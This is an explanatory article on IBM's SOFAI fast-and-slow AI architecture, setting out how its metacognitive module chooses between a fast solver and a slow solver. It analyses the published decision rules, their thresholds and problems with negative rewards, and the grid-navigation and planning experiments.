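# SOFAI: IBM's fast-and-slow AI architecture and the module that chooses between its solvers

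## What SOFAI is and where it came from

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) is a software architecture that IBM Research and university collaborators have been working on since 2020. It combines fast solvers, which answer from past experience, with slow solvers, which reason or search through the problem and usually need more time and computing power. A metacognitive module receives a fast solver's answer and either accepts it or calls a slow solver. The designers took the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) divides human thought in a similar way.

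In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, the input is a set of stacked blocks, a target arrangement and the allowed moves, and a solution is a list of moves that produces the target. Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, gave such problems to a version of SOFAI whose fast solver is Plansformer, a language model that the team had trained further on planning problems. Plansformer writes a whole plan in about two seconds, but the plan may be wrong, so the metacognitive module runs it through a validator, a program that simulates the plan and returns the fraction of goals it reaches. If the plan reaches all of them, SOFAI adopts it and stops. Otherwise, the module estimates, from the problem's size and records of similar problems, whether a slow planner could finish in the time left. If so, it starts a conventional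 planner such as Fast Downward, which searches through possible sequences of moves, and uses that planner's result. If not, SOFAI uses Plansformer's plan, provided the plan meets a minimum level of correctness.

Planning is a convenient example because a validator exists. SOFAI's other early task, moving through a grid with hidden penalties, has no equivalent test for a single move, so the module has to rely on the confidence the fast solver assigns to its answer and the record of how earlier moves turned out.

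### Two systems and the notion of metacognition

According to Kahneman, two systems work together to produce human decisions. System 1 operates "with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control" (Kahneman, quoted in Gurevich and Blass, 2024, *On logic and generative AI*). It handles tasks such as recognising a face, grabbing something about to fall, or doing a very simple sum. It relies on shortcuts, which sometimes give wrong answers, and it usually offers no explanation. System 2 takes over when a problem is too complex for System 1, such as a long calculation or a choice with several competing criteria. It demands full attention, so a person can handle only one such task at a time.

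Tasks can move from System 2 to System 1. People learn to read deliberately and later read without effort, because System 1 can draw on the experience they gained while using System 2. Kahneman calls this skill learning. Some tasks, such as complex arithmetic, stay with System 2 however often a person does them.

For the arrangement to work, a person has to notice when a problem is too hard for System 1. This is a case of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to machines. Following the psychologists Flavell and Nelson, they define metacognition as the processes a system uses to monitor and control its own cognitive activities in order to make better decisions. In SOFAI, monitoring means tracking how each solver has performed and how confident the fast solver is on the current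 problem, and control means deciding which solver's answer to use.

### The parts

SOFAI defines a solver as "fast" mainly by the source of its answers. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, describe fast solvers as acting solely on past experience, their own or other solvers', without reasoning systematically about the current problem. The 2021 paper also assumed that a fast solver runs in constant time, whatever the size of the problem. That speed applies only once the solver has experience to draw on, and a learned solver needs time for training before its first problem.

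A slow solver works through a problem in several steps. It may search, draw logical inferences, sample repeatedly, or use chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It often takes longer on larger problems.

SOFAI's fast and slow solvers correspond only loosely to machine learning and symbolic reasoning, though the papers often equate them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), the paper that started the project, called the parallel "very loose". In the grid version, for example, the slow solver also depends on training. It is a psychological model of how people choose among several options, and it weighs the available moves using numbers computed beforehand by a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. It counts as slow because it works through those numbers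 step by step.

While SOFAI is solving a problem, its metacognitive module decides whether to keep the fast answer or call the slow solver. It starts with a quick check and, if that fails, makes a fuller comparison of the expected gain and the resources required. Between problems, the module learns by storing the latest decisions and updating the fast solvers. It also reflects by solving some past problems again with the slow solver alone, comparing the results with what SOFAI did, and adjusting later choices accordingly. The first working version, in 2022, could choose between solvers but did not yet include reflection, and in the early designs a separate component updated the records.

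Three stores of information support all this:

- The model of self holds SOFAI's past decisions, the solver that made each one, the time and memory it took and the reward it earned. It also tracks the resources still available.
- The model of the world describes the tasks, the environment and the actions open to the solvers.
- The model of others covers the knowledge and beliefs of other agents in the same environment. The grid experiments have no other agents and leave it out.

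Of these, the model of self matters most for choosing a solver because it provides the estimates of what each solver is likely to achieve. The quality of those estimates depends on how relevant the stored cases are. As an acknowledged simplification, the 2021 paper assumes enough past experience "about exactly the same problem" and leaves aside when two problems are similar enough to learn from each other.

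Other programs inspired by dual-process psychology separate fast and slow thinking less sharply. In ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human cognition, memory and rules interact to produce both quick and deliberate behaviour, and no component is "the fast system". Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues present SOFAI's separation of the two as its distinguishing feature. In their 2025 article, Fabiano and colleagues also give a practical reason for the separation: a designer can add or remove solvers over time, and only the metacognitive module needs to keep track of which ones are present.

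### The fast solver always goes first

In SOFAI, an incoming problem automatically triggers the fast solver. The slow solver starts only if the metacognitive module calls it, so the module chooses between using the fast solver alone and following it with the slow one.

This ordering lets the module use the fast solver's candidate answer and confidence as evidence when it decides whether to call the slow solver. The authors distinguish this from algorithm selection, an established technique in which a program picks one method from a portfolio. The ordering also means that SOFAI spends time running the fast solver even on problems that the slow solver would have finished sooner. On problems from Ferry, another planning benchmark, the 2025 article reports an average of 0.08 seconds for Fast Downward alone and 1.99 seconds for the version of SOFAI that combines it with Plansformer.

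How often the module chooses between solvers depends on the task. In the grid, it chooses at each move, so a single path can mix moves from both solvers. In planning, it chooses once, because both planners produce complete plans. The 2021 paper predicted that the module would have less influence when it chooses only once, but that solvers that build whole sequences would bring more knowledge of the domain.

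The SOFAI papers explicitly do not assume that the slow solver gives the better answer whenever there is time for it. They argue this partly by analogy with people, who handle perception well with System 1, and cite work by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton on why biased minds can make better inferences. The researchers also expect a fast solver to overtake a slow one on some tasks once it has accumulated enough experience. A slow solver can also run out of time. In the planning experiments, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem, the slow solver Fast Downward alone solved 51 per cent of the Blocksworld instances, while the fast solver Plansformer alone solved 68 per cent. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the slow solver may nevertheless finish first on a very simple problem, as happens in Ferry.

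Slow answers are not guaranteed to be better, so the module must do more than check whether enough time remains and whether the improvement would be worth it. It also needs an estimate of how well each solver will do on the problem at hand, and much of the design exists to supply one.

### From a list of questions to working systems

The project has roots in work on machine ethics. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, a short 2019 paper by Rossi and Loreggia, used Kahneman's theory to frame systems that reason with both preferences and ethical priorities. Francesca Rossi of IBM has been the project's most visible advocate since then. According to the project's *Panels and Podcasts* web page, she moderated a panel on fast and slow thinking in AI at the 2020 AAAI conference, with Kahneman and the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

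Booch and colleagues released their paper in October 2020 and published it in the AAAI proceedings in May 2021, in a section for "Blue Sky" papers. It lists ten groups of research questions and presents no system or experiments. The questions include which factors should trigger a switch from fast to slow and when a problem should go back to the fast system. Booch and colleagues suggested some possible triggers for the switch to slow: the fast system finds no solution, a mistake would be dangerous, or a third party will need an explanation. They also asked whether particular ethical theories belong to one system or the other. They drew on a broader range of psychology than the later papers did, including Yuval Noah Harari's ideas on storytelling and Michael Graziano's on consciousness, which SOFAI as built does not use.

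The 2021 paper on metacognition turned some of these questions into a design called SOFAI. It described the module's two-stage assessment and announced two test cases, but reported no results. The first results came in January 2022, in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) ran the architecture on small grids and found that the slow solver made a smaller share of the moves as experience accumulated. In the acknowledgements, they thank Kahneman for his "continuous support" and for many discussions, which shows his interest but is not evidence that the program works the way people do.

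The planning version followed in March 2023. SOFAI-v2, which appeared in 2024, colours graphs under constraints and gives the fast solver feedback before turning to the slow one. A later version, SOFAI-LM, pairs a language model with a reasoning model. Two journal articles then brought the earlier work together. Fabiano and colleagues covered grids and planning in the August 2025 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues published a fuller study of the grid, including the module's pseudocode, in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that October.

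### What the design is for

The journal articles set a testable goal of building a general architecture that makes better and faster decisions than either kind of solver alone. The researchers also hope it will show some human-like behaviours, such as learning skills and taking more care when the stakes are high.

IBM publicly describes a wider purpose for SOFAI. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article by IBM staff writer Brodsky, Rossi says her team wanted to combine neural and symbolic methods "without forcing them into a single hybrid". She presents SOFAI as a way to govern systems made of many models and tools. Separate evaluators would compare a language model's output with company policy, ethical standards or local rules, and an organisation could change the evaluators without retraining the model. She also says SOFAI would use less energy, because the more computationally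 demanding solvers run less often, and would let people audit which solver made a decision.

These claims are not equally well supported. The design allows auditing because the model of self records which solver made each decision. The energy saving is plausible, but the two 2025 journal articles report running time, not energy. *Communications of the ACM* gives aligning language models with human values as an example of where the team is extending SOFAI, but neither the grid nor the planning experiments test this. Brodsky also writes that slow solvers' answers "are more accurate", an assumption the research papers avoid.

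### Do the two systems exist?

The psychology behind SOFAI is disputed. Dual-process theories describe one system as fast, automatic and effortless, and the other as slow, deliberate and effortful. The psychologists Keren and Schul object that these features do not reliably occur together. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), they argue that experiments can separate speed, consciousness and effort, so a process may be fast but deliberate, or slow but automatic. If so, "System 1" and "System 2" are labels for two typical combinations, and many processes will fit neither.

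SOFAI's developers have never claimed much about whether the two systems exist in the human mind. Booch and colleagues called them "metaphors and short-hands for two broad classes of information processing". Both 2025 articles say that the design aims to simulate how the two modes of decision-making interact, not to copy the brain at the neurological and physiological level. Neither article cites Keren and Schul, so this is better read as a statement of intent than as a reply to their objection. It would not fully answer that objection, which concerns the mind as psychologists study it and does not depend on how the brain is built. Fabiano and colleagues are also not quite consistent with the disclaimer, since they cite brain-imaging research to support keeping metacognition in a separate component.

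The objection has less force as a criticism of the engineering, because SOFAI can work even when speed, effort and accuracy don't go together. It needs one solver that answers from experience, another that works on the problem, and a reasonable estimate of the resources each will use and how well each will do. The Ferry results are a small example of such a mismatch within SOFAI. The "slow" planner was some 25 times quicker than the "fast" one, and the only harm was wasted time. The labels are even harder to apply to language models, since Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues list a language model as a typical fast solver and chain of thought, which language models produce, as a slow method.

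The objection is stronger against the claim that SOFAI behaves like a person. Supporting that claim would require comparing SOFAI with people, which the 2022 paper does not do. It measures how "human-like" a path is by comparing it with paths generated by the psychological choice model, which is also SOFAI's slow solver.

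## How the metacognitive module chooses between fast and slow

The metacognitive module chooses a solver by a fixed procedure. It compares the fast solver's confidence, along with averages from the model of self, with thresholds the designer has set. SOFAI's researchers have published three versions of the procedure, one described in words in 2021 and two written in pseudo-code (an outline of a program's steps) in 2022 and 2025. Both pseudo-code versions are for the grid task, in which SOFAI has no information about where the goal is. SOFAI loses 4 points for each move and another 50 for each broken constraint, and it gains 10 for reaching the goal.

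### Two checks, one cheap and one costly

The 2021 paper on metacognition calls the quick check MC1 and the fuller comparison MC2. If there isn't enough time and memory to complete both, the module uses the fast answer. Otherwise, MC1 compares the fast solver's confidence with the reward expected for the task. If the confidence is high enough for that reward, the module uses the fast answer, and if not, MC2 begins. The paper does not explain how to compare a confidence between 0 and 1 with a reward. The later versions compare confidence with a number that the designer chooses.

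MC2 estimates how much better the slow solver would do and what running it would cost. The module calls the slow solver only if

expected reward of the slow solver − expected reward of the fast answer > expected cost of the slow solver.

To evaluate the fast solver's answer, the module approximates the immediate and future reward that the same action has brought in the same situation, which keeps the calculation short. It then multiplies this reward by the solver's confidence, so an action worth 100 points at a confidence of 0.6 counts as 60. The researchers call this a "risk-adverse" way of combining the two numbers and planned to try others.

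The module has two checks because choosing a solver also uses resources. In the 2021 design, the model of self records how much the module has consumed. The researchers expected the fast answer to be good enough in many cases, and a full comparison would then be wasteful. They liken MC1 to the rapid, unconscious assessments people make of their own thinking, and MC2 to conscious introspection.

### The thresholds of 2022

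Ganapini and colleagues wrote this scheme as pseudo-code with five thresholds (t1 to t4 and t6). They tried many combinations of values and reported results for one.

| Threshold | Value | Number that the module compares with it |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 200 | Past moves from this cell, by either solver |
| t2 | 0.8 | Reward so far on this trajectory, divided by the average reward so far at this cell |
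| t3 | 0.4 | The fast solver's confidence |
| t6 | 1 | Past moves from this cell by the slow solver |
| t4 | 0 | Expected gain from the slow solver, divided by its expected cost |

A trajectory is the sequence of moves from start to goal. The thresholds t1, t2 and t3 belong to MC1. If any of the three numbers is at or below its threshold, the module goes on to MC2. In the pseudo-code, the fast move must therefore pass all three tests to be accepted, but according to the accompanying text, passing any one is enough. The pseudo-code fits the purpose of the check better, since the rule in the text would allow a move to be accepted on high confidence alone, even with no experience.

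MC2 starts with t6. If the slow solver has moved from this cell no more than once, the module has too little to go on and picks a solver at random. Otherwise, it calculates the expected cost:

expected cost = slow solver's average time for one move ÷ time left for the trajectory.

The module calls the slow solver if this cost is at most 1 and the gain divided by the cost exceeds t4. Before the call, the module in this version also sets how much weight the slow solver gives to avoiding penalties and to reaching the goal.

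With t1 set to 200, the fast solver needs a long record at a cell before MC1 can accept its move there. If each of the experiment's 1,000 trajectories passed through a particular cell once, the module would send the first 200 decisions at that cell to MC2. At rarely visited cells, MC1 would never accept a fast move.

Setting t4 to 0 makes the cost almost irrelevant. The cost is always positive, so dividing the gain by it cannot change whether the result is above or below zero. A slow move that uses 1 per cent of the remaining time and one that uses 99 per cent therefore both pass the test as long as the slow solver's expected reward is higher by any amount. The 2021 scheme weighed gain against cost, but with this setting the 2022 rule requires only that the gain is positive and that the slow move fits in the remaining time.

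### Expected reward and confidence

The expected reward of a move is an average over the records in the model of self. For a move a from a cell s, Ganapini and colleagues define it as

E(R | s, a) = Σ P(rᵢ | s, a) × rᵢ,

where each rᵢ is a reward that followed this move in the past, and P is how often it did. Suppose, counting only immediate rewards, that SOFAI has made a move ten times. Nine times it cost 4 points, and once it also broke a constraint and cost 54. The expected reward is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−54), or −9.

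Confidence depends on how often SOFAI chooses the move and how much its rewards vary:

c(s, a) = sigmoid((r − 0.5) ÷ (σ + 10⁻¹⁰)).

Here r is the probability of choosing move a in cell s, σ is the standard deviation of that move's past rewards, and the small added number prevents division by zero. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. A move's confidence is therefore above 0.5 if SOFAI chooses it more than half the time and below 0.5 if SOFAI chooses it less often. The more the rewards vary, the closer the confidence is to 0.5.

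With rewards of this size, the formula mostly gives confidences near 0, 0.5 or 1. The rewards in the example have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if SOFAI chooses the move 80 per cent of the time, the confidence is sigmoid(0.3 ÷ 15), or about 0.505. If all ten moves had lost exactly 4 points, the standard deviation would be zero and the confidence practically 1. A move with equally steady rewards that SOFAI chooses only 30 per cent of the time would have a confidence of practically 0.

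Confidence falls to the threshold of 0.4 only if the standard deviation of the rewards is no more than about 1.2 points, even for a move that SOFAI almost never chooses. A single broken constraint among a few dozen records pushes the standard deviation well above that. As printed, the confidence test sends uncommon moves with steady rewards to MC2, including most moves that SOFAI has tried only once. It does not send a move that sometimes works and sometimes loses 50 extra points, because that move's confidence is close to 0.5, though a designer worried about penalties would probably want it to. If the program first rescales rewards to small numbers, the confidence values will be more evenly spread, but the paper does not mention such a step.

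### The rule of 2025

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues rewrote the procedure around a single risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1, which states how serious errors would be. For each move that the fast solver proposes, the module goes through these steps:

1. It calculates its trust in the fast solver, which is the lower of two numbers: the solver's confidence in this move and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint.
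2. It considers the slow solver if trust is at or below risk aversion, or if the reward so far is less than 0.95 times the average at this cell. If neither holds, the fast move stands.
3. It divides the slow solver's expected time by the time left. If this expected cost is greater than 1, the fast move stands.
4. With a small probability, ε × (1 − risk aversion), it skips the remaining comparison and chooses between the solvers with equal odds. This keeps some exploration going.
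5. Otherwise, it calls the slow solver if the expected gain in reward is at least the expected cost minus a reflection term, a correction that the module updates between problems.
6. If the gain is too small, the fast move stands.

The new element in step 1 is the fast solver's clean record, which covers all its past moves, whatever the cell. Because the module takes the lower of the two numbers, trust can't exceed this record anywhere in the grid, even when the solver is confident. If the clean record is 0.6 and risk aversion is 0.8, every fast move goes on to the later steps, including moves from cells where the fast solver has never made a mistake. The record can take a long time to improve. A solver with 60 clean moves out of 100 would need 101 more in a row to exceed 0.8, assuming that the module weights all past moves equally.

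The rule uses risk aversion in three places. A higher value makes it harder for the fast move to pass step 2 and reduces the random choices in step 4. It also magnifies the penalties for broken constraints in the expected rewards of step 5, though the article does not give the formula. Confidence now appears only in step 1, so once the module reaches step 5, a fast move with a confidence of 0.9 has the same chance of being kept as one with a confidence of 0.1 if their expected rewards are equal.

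The 2025 pseudo-code also drops the two experience counts, t1 and t6, and does not specify the slow solver's expected reward in a cell where it has never moved. This value matters most when risk aversion is 1, because the module then never chooses at random, and the slow solver can get its first turn in a cell only if the comparison in step 5 already favours it. A default of 0 would often favour the slow solver, since recorded rewards in the grid are mostly negative, but this is a guess about the program.

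### One decision worked through

Suppose the fast solver proposes a move with a confidence of 0.7, and 60 per cent of its past moves have broken no constraint. Risk aversion is 0.8. The trajectory has earned −70 points so far, compared with an average of −80 at this cell. The time left is 100 milliseconds, and the slow solver needs about 20 for a move, close to its speed in the 2025 experiments, where it averaged 236 milliseconds for trajectories of 11.5 moves. The expected reward is −60 with the slow solver and −90 with the fast move. The reflection term is zero.

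Trust is the lower of 0.7 and 0.6, so it is 0.6. The reward so far does not trigger the slow solver, because −70 is above 0.95 × (−80), or −76. Low trust does, because 0.6 is below the risk aversion of 0.8. The expected cost is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, so there is enough time. The article does not give a value for ε, but if it were 0.1, the chance of a random choice would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. In the other 98 per cent of cases, the module would call the slow solver, because the gain of −60 − (−90), or 30, is greater than the cost of 0.2.

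Changing one number at a time shows which parts of the rule have the most influence. The table leaves out the rare random choices.

| Change to the example | What settles the decision | Solver used |
|---|---|---|
| None | A gain of 30 against a cost of 0.2 | Slow |
| Risk aversion is 0.5 | Trust of 0.6 is higher, and the reward so far is normal | Fast |
| Only 15 milliseconds are left | The cost is 1.33, so there is too little time | Fast |
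| The slow solver's expected reward is −89 | A gain of 1 against a cost of 0.2 | Slow |
| The slow solver's expected reward is −89.9 | A gain of 0.1 against a cost of 0.2 | Fast |

With risk aversion at 0.5, the module keeps the fast move without calculating that the slow solver would probably do 30 points better. Any first check that saves effort by not looking at everything can miss a better option, and here the designer controls that risk with one number, the risk aversion setting.

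The time check also has a weakness: it compares the time for a single slow move with the time left for the whole trajectory. With 25 milliseconds left, a slow move that takes 20 milliseconds would give a ratio of 0.8 and could easily go ahead, leaving 5 milliseconds for all later moves.

### Risk aversion at 0 and at 1

At a risk aversion of 1, the first check accepts nothing because trust can never be greater than 1, so the module always considers the slow solver. At a risk aversion of 0, trust triggers the slow solver only if the confidence or the clean record is exactly zero. In practice, the module then relies on the reward so far to detect problems.

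Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tested risk aversions of 0 and 1 with a fast solver that made a random move a quarter of the time. The slow solver made 22 per cent of the moves at 0 and 34 per cent at 1. So even at 1, the most cautious setting, the fast solver made about two-thirds of the moves. According to the pseudo-code, the first check could not have accepted any of those moves, so the module must have kept them because time was short or the expected gain was too small.

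The article does not state the risk aversion used in its main comparison of SOFAI with the separate solvers. For this fast solver, it appears to have been 1, because the average reward and standard deviation match those in the test at that value, apart from rounding. If so, and if the program follows the pseudo-code, every decision in that run went on to the later steps, so the quick check saved no effort. The results support the gain comparison more directly than they support having two stages.

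### When the rewards are negative

Several of the printed formulas work as intended only with positive rewards, but nearly all rewards in the grid are negative. Every move subtracts at least 4 points, so the total reward stays below zero from the first move until the goal. A trajectory can finish above zero only if it reaches the goal within two moves and breaks no constraint.

The clearest case is the 2022 ratio test, which is meant to trigger MC2 when a trajectory is doing worse than usual. It works when rewards are positive. If the average is 100 and the trajectory has earned 60, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the module moves on to MC2. When rewards are negative, the test can do the reverse. If the average is −60, a trajectory at −120 is doing twice as badly as usual but passes with a ratio of 2, while a trajectory at −30 is doing well but triggers MC2 with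 a ratio of 0.5. The version that Ganapini and colleagues presented at an AAAI symposium in November 2022 has the same test and settings.

This reversal would do limited damage, because a trajectory that is going badly can still reach MC2 through low confidence or limited experience, and the threshold of 200 moves per cell keeps MC2 in use for much of the experiment. But at a cell with a long record, the ratio test would direct the module's effort to the wrong trajectories.

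The 2025 rule corrects the main problem by replacing the ratio with a direct comparison, so a reward far below average now triggers the slow solver whether rewards are positive or negative. The tolerance of 0.95 still works backwards when the average is negative. Its stated purpose is to ignore trajectories that are only slightly below average, but if the average is −100, the threshold is −95, so a trajectory at −97 triggers the slow solver although it is slightly better than average. The effect is small at 0.95 but grows as the tolerance falls. At 0.5, any trajectory below −50 would count as bad.

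If the program used this line as printed, a lower tolerance should therefore lead to more slow moves, but in the experiments the lowest tolerance led to the fewest. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues ran the system with tolerances of 0.5, 0.95 and 1. In the grids with three penalised actions, with the same partly random fast solver and no reflection, the slow solver made 13, 25 and 27 per cent of the moves. With four penalised actions, the figures were 12, 21 and 20 per cent. The researchers describe fewer slow calls at lower tolerances as the expected result, which it would be if rewards were positive.

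These figures suggest that the program does not apply the printed line to negative rewards as written. It might divide the average by the tolerance, which would put the threshold at −200 when the average is −100 and the tolerance is 0.5. The 2022 ratio test would also produce fewer slow calls at lower tolerances, while still picking out the wrong trajectories, so the figures alone cannot identify the rule. The code is available under an open licence, so readers can find the rule in the line that makes this comparison.

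The tolerance results also show that this test cannot have used a risk aversion of 1 if the program otherwise follows the pseudo-code. At that setting, every decision already goes past the first check because of trust, so changing the tolerance would have no effect.

Multiplying a reward by confidence causes a similar problem when the reward is negative. If two moves each have an expected reward of −60, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, the products are −54 and −30, so the less certain move looks better. The 2021 scheme makes this calculation in MC2, where it would make the module less likely to question a doubtful fast answer. In 2022, the fast solver uses the same product to choose its moves. A move that SOFAI has tried only once, and that broke a constraint, can then have a confidence and a product of practically 0, which ranks it above any move with a clearly negative product. Favouring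 such a move is hard to reconcile with calling the calculation risk-averse, although some learning methods favour little-tried options on purpose. In the 2025 version, the fast solver avoids the problem by choosing moves by expected reward alone, except when it deliberately moves at random.

### Weighing points against fractions of time

The final comparison in the 2025 rule has a scale problem. The gain is in reward points, while the cost is a fraction of the remaining time and is at most 1 when the module reaches this step. Saving one move is worth 4 points, and avoiding one broken constraint is worth 50. Leaving aside the reflection term, which can shift the comparison by at most 1, the cost can change the decision only if the expected gain is between 0 and 1 point.

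Such small gains can occur because the expected rewards are averages and the two solvers often have similar records. Cost then breaks the tie in favour of the fast move. But the rule saves less time than a designer would expect if they read it as a trade-off between quality and time. In the worked example, even if the slow solver took all of the remaining 100 milliseconds, the gain of 30 would far exceed the cost of 1.

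*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes the same grid system but adds a step missing from the pseudo-code, in which the module normalises the gain "to make it comparable with the cost". The article does not explain how, though the method could determine the outcome in many cases. If the module divided gains by 200 points, for example, the gain of 30 would become 0.15, which is less than the cost of 0.2, so the module would keep the fast move.

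That article also defines the gain differently. In the pseudo-code, the module compares the slow solver's record with the expected reward of the move the fast solver has proposed. In the *Communications of the ACM* version, it compares that record with the average of all stored decisions at the cell, by either solver. The module would then miss an unusually bad fast move in a cell with a good history. The average also includes the slow solver's own decisions, which shrinks the difference. If the slow solver made three-quarters of the stored moves and does 30 points better than the fast solver, the calculated gain is only a quarter of that, or 7.5 points.

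Under the pseudo-code's definition, the fast solver has an advantage because it usually proposes the move with the best average record, while the slow solver's expected reward is an average over all the moves it has made from that cell. Suppose one move has averaged −60 and another −100, and the slow solver has chosen the better one three times out of four, for an average of −70. If the fast solver proposes the −60 move, the expected gain from using the slow solver is −10, so the module keeps the fast move. If the fast solver instead picks a move at random and proposes the −100 one, the gain is 30 and the module calls the slow solver. The calculation is less clear-cut when expected rewards include later moves, because the same first move may turn out better if the slow solver also makes the next ones. Still, it helps explain how the rule can favour experience even if the slow solver has not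 become any worse.

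## Constrained grid navigation

SOFAI's researchers tested these rules on a nine-by-nine grid, where the program has to get from a start cell to a goal cell one move at a time. It can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. One move in ten ends in a different neighbouring cell from the one chosen, picked at random. The program knows which cell it is in, but not where the goal is or which moves and cells carry penalties.

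A constraint can apply to a direction of movement, a particular cell or all cells of one colour. These are penalty constraints, meaning that breaking one lowers the score but other gains can outweigh the loss. A violation loses 50 points and a move loses 4, so breaking a constraint improves the score only if it saves at least 13 moves. No two cells are more than eight moves apart, so detours that long should be rare, and the best path will usually break a constraint only where there is no way round it.

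*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) used almost the same task before SOFAI existed as a program. It took the layout from earlier work on learning constraints and deducted 4√2 points, about 5.7, for a diagonal move because it covers more distance. The SOFAI papers deduct 4 points for every move, but they differ in how many penalties a grid contains. The 2022 grids had two constrained directions, six penalised cells and twelve cells with penalised colours. The main 2025 experiments had 18 penalised cells and four constrained directions, so half of all possible moves incurred an extra 50-point penalty wherever SOFAI made them.

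### A fast solver that remembers

The 2025 fast solver looks up its current cell in the model of self and picks the move that has led to the highest average reward over the rest of the trajectory. If SOFAI has never visited the cell, the solver picks a move at random. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues built five versions of the solver, which make 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of their moves at random, to test whether the metacognitive module could work with solvers of different quality.

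Without random moves, the solver can go round in circles, because it repeats the same choice in a cell for as long as that choice has the best record. An occasional random move gets it out of the loop. On its own, the version with no random moves averaged 21.55 moves per trajectory, while the version with 25 per cent random moves averaged 12.15 and also scored higher.

### A slow solver that weighs two aims

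The slow solver is based on Multi-alternative Decision Field Theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose between options when they care about more than one attribute. MDFT builds up a preference for each option over many small steps, each using only one attribute, chosen at random. In the grid, the options are the available moves, and the attributes are obeying the constraints and reaching the goal quickly.

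The calculation uses three matrices:

- M, the evaluation matrix, holds a score for each move on each attribute.
- C, the contrast matrix, compares each move with the average of the others.
- S, the feedback matrix, carries over the preferences from the previous step in a weakened form and makes similar moves compete with each other.

At each step, the model computes the momentary advantage of every move, V = C × M × W, where W picks out the attribute that currently has attention. It then updates the preferences:

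P(t + 1) = S × P(t) + V(t + 1).

All preferences start at zero. In the 2025 version, the solver stops when one of them reaches a threshold, and it makes that move.

Ganapini and colleagues illustrate the matrices with a student choosing between a salad, a burrito and vegetable pasta. The table below applies their numbers to a cautious move, a direct move and one in between. The agent attends to the goal in step 1 and to the constraints in step 2.

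| Move | Score for reaching the goal | Score for obeying constraints | Preference after step 1 | Preference after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.79 |
| Direct | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| In between | 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.82 |

In step 1, the direct move scores 5 and the other two average 1.5, so its advantage is 3.5. The cautious move scores 1 against an average of 3.5, so its advantage is −2.5. In step 2, the cautious move has an advantage of 5 − 2, or 3. The model adds 0.9 times the old preference of −2.5, or −2.25, and a correction of 0.04 for competition with the in-between move. The result is 0.79, and the cautious move is now ahead.

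With a threshold of 3, the solver would have stopped after step 1 and made the direct move. If attention had fallen on the constraints first, the cautious move would have reached the threshold instead. Two runs from the same cell can therefore produce different moves. A higher threshold makes it more likely that both attributes affect the choice.

How often attention goes to each attribute depends on the trajectory so far. In 2022, the researchers tried three versions. One shifted attention to the constraints when the trajectory had already broken many of them, another shifted it to the goal when the path had become too long, and the third did both. In 2025, they compared the trajectory's length with the average length of trajectories reaching the same cell. The longer it was relative to that average, the more often attention went to reaching the goal.

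A simpler method would be to average the two scores with fixed weights, but Glazier and colleagues prove that MDFT can produce patterns of choice that this average cannot. For example, an agent interested only in the goal might choose three moves with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and an agent interested only in the constraints might choose them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People facing such a choice tend to prefer the middle option, which psychologists call the compromise effect. Under any weighted average, the middle move has a probability of 1/3 and the other two share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them is always at least as likely as the middle one. MDFT can make the middle move the most likely. In their tests on 100 random grids, MDFT also reached the goal in fewer moves and broke fewer constraints than the weighted average.

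The scores in M come from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the total future reward of each move from each cell. Q-learning runs once on the grid with its penalties and once on a copy without them. The slow solver therefore starts with a good deal of indirect information about where the goal and the penalties are, while the fast solver starts with an empty record. The times reported for the slow solver appear to exclude this training time.

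This also means that SOFAI's own inputs are enough to build a strong competitor. Once the Q-learning scores for the constrained grid exist, a program could make the highest-scoring move in every cell without any deliberation. The 2022 study included an agent trained this way, but the 2025 tables do not.

### The 2022 study and its measure of "human-like"

Ganapini and colleagues compared the three versions of SOFAI with its fast solver alone, its slow solver alone and two reinforcement-learning agents, one trained to avoid the penalties and one trained to ignore them. Each program produced 1,000 trajectories on each of ten randomly generated grids. The fast solver alone did very badly on path length, reward and time, while the others were broadly comparable. SOFAI did better than either of its own solvers on reward and time, though its lead over the slow solver was mainly in time. It eventually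 became quicker even than the fast solver alone, whose paths had so many moves that they took longer in total.

The reinforcement-learning agents did about as well as SOFAI, so a trained table of scores is already a good solution to the grid task. The results can therefore show that the metacognitive module combines two solvers sensibly, but not that the task needs both.

The researchers also measured how "human-like" the paths were, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 if they have nothing in common. SOFAI's paths diverged much less from the reference paths than the fast solver's did, and the version that turned to the constraints after many violations came closest.

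The reference paths came from MDFT, SOFAI's own slow solver, so "human-like" here means "similar to MDFT". MDFT made many of SOFAI's moves, and SOFAI's fast solver learned from those moves. A fast solver working alone had neither advantage. The design therefore guaranteed some similarity between SOFAI and MDFT, regardless of how people would navigate the same grid.

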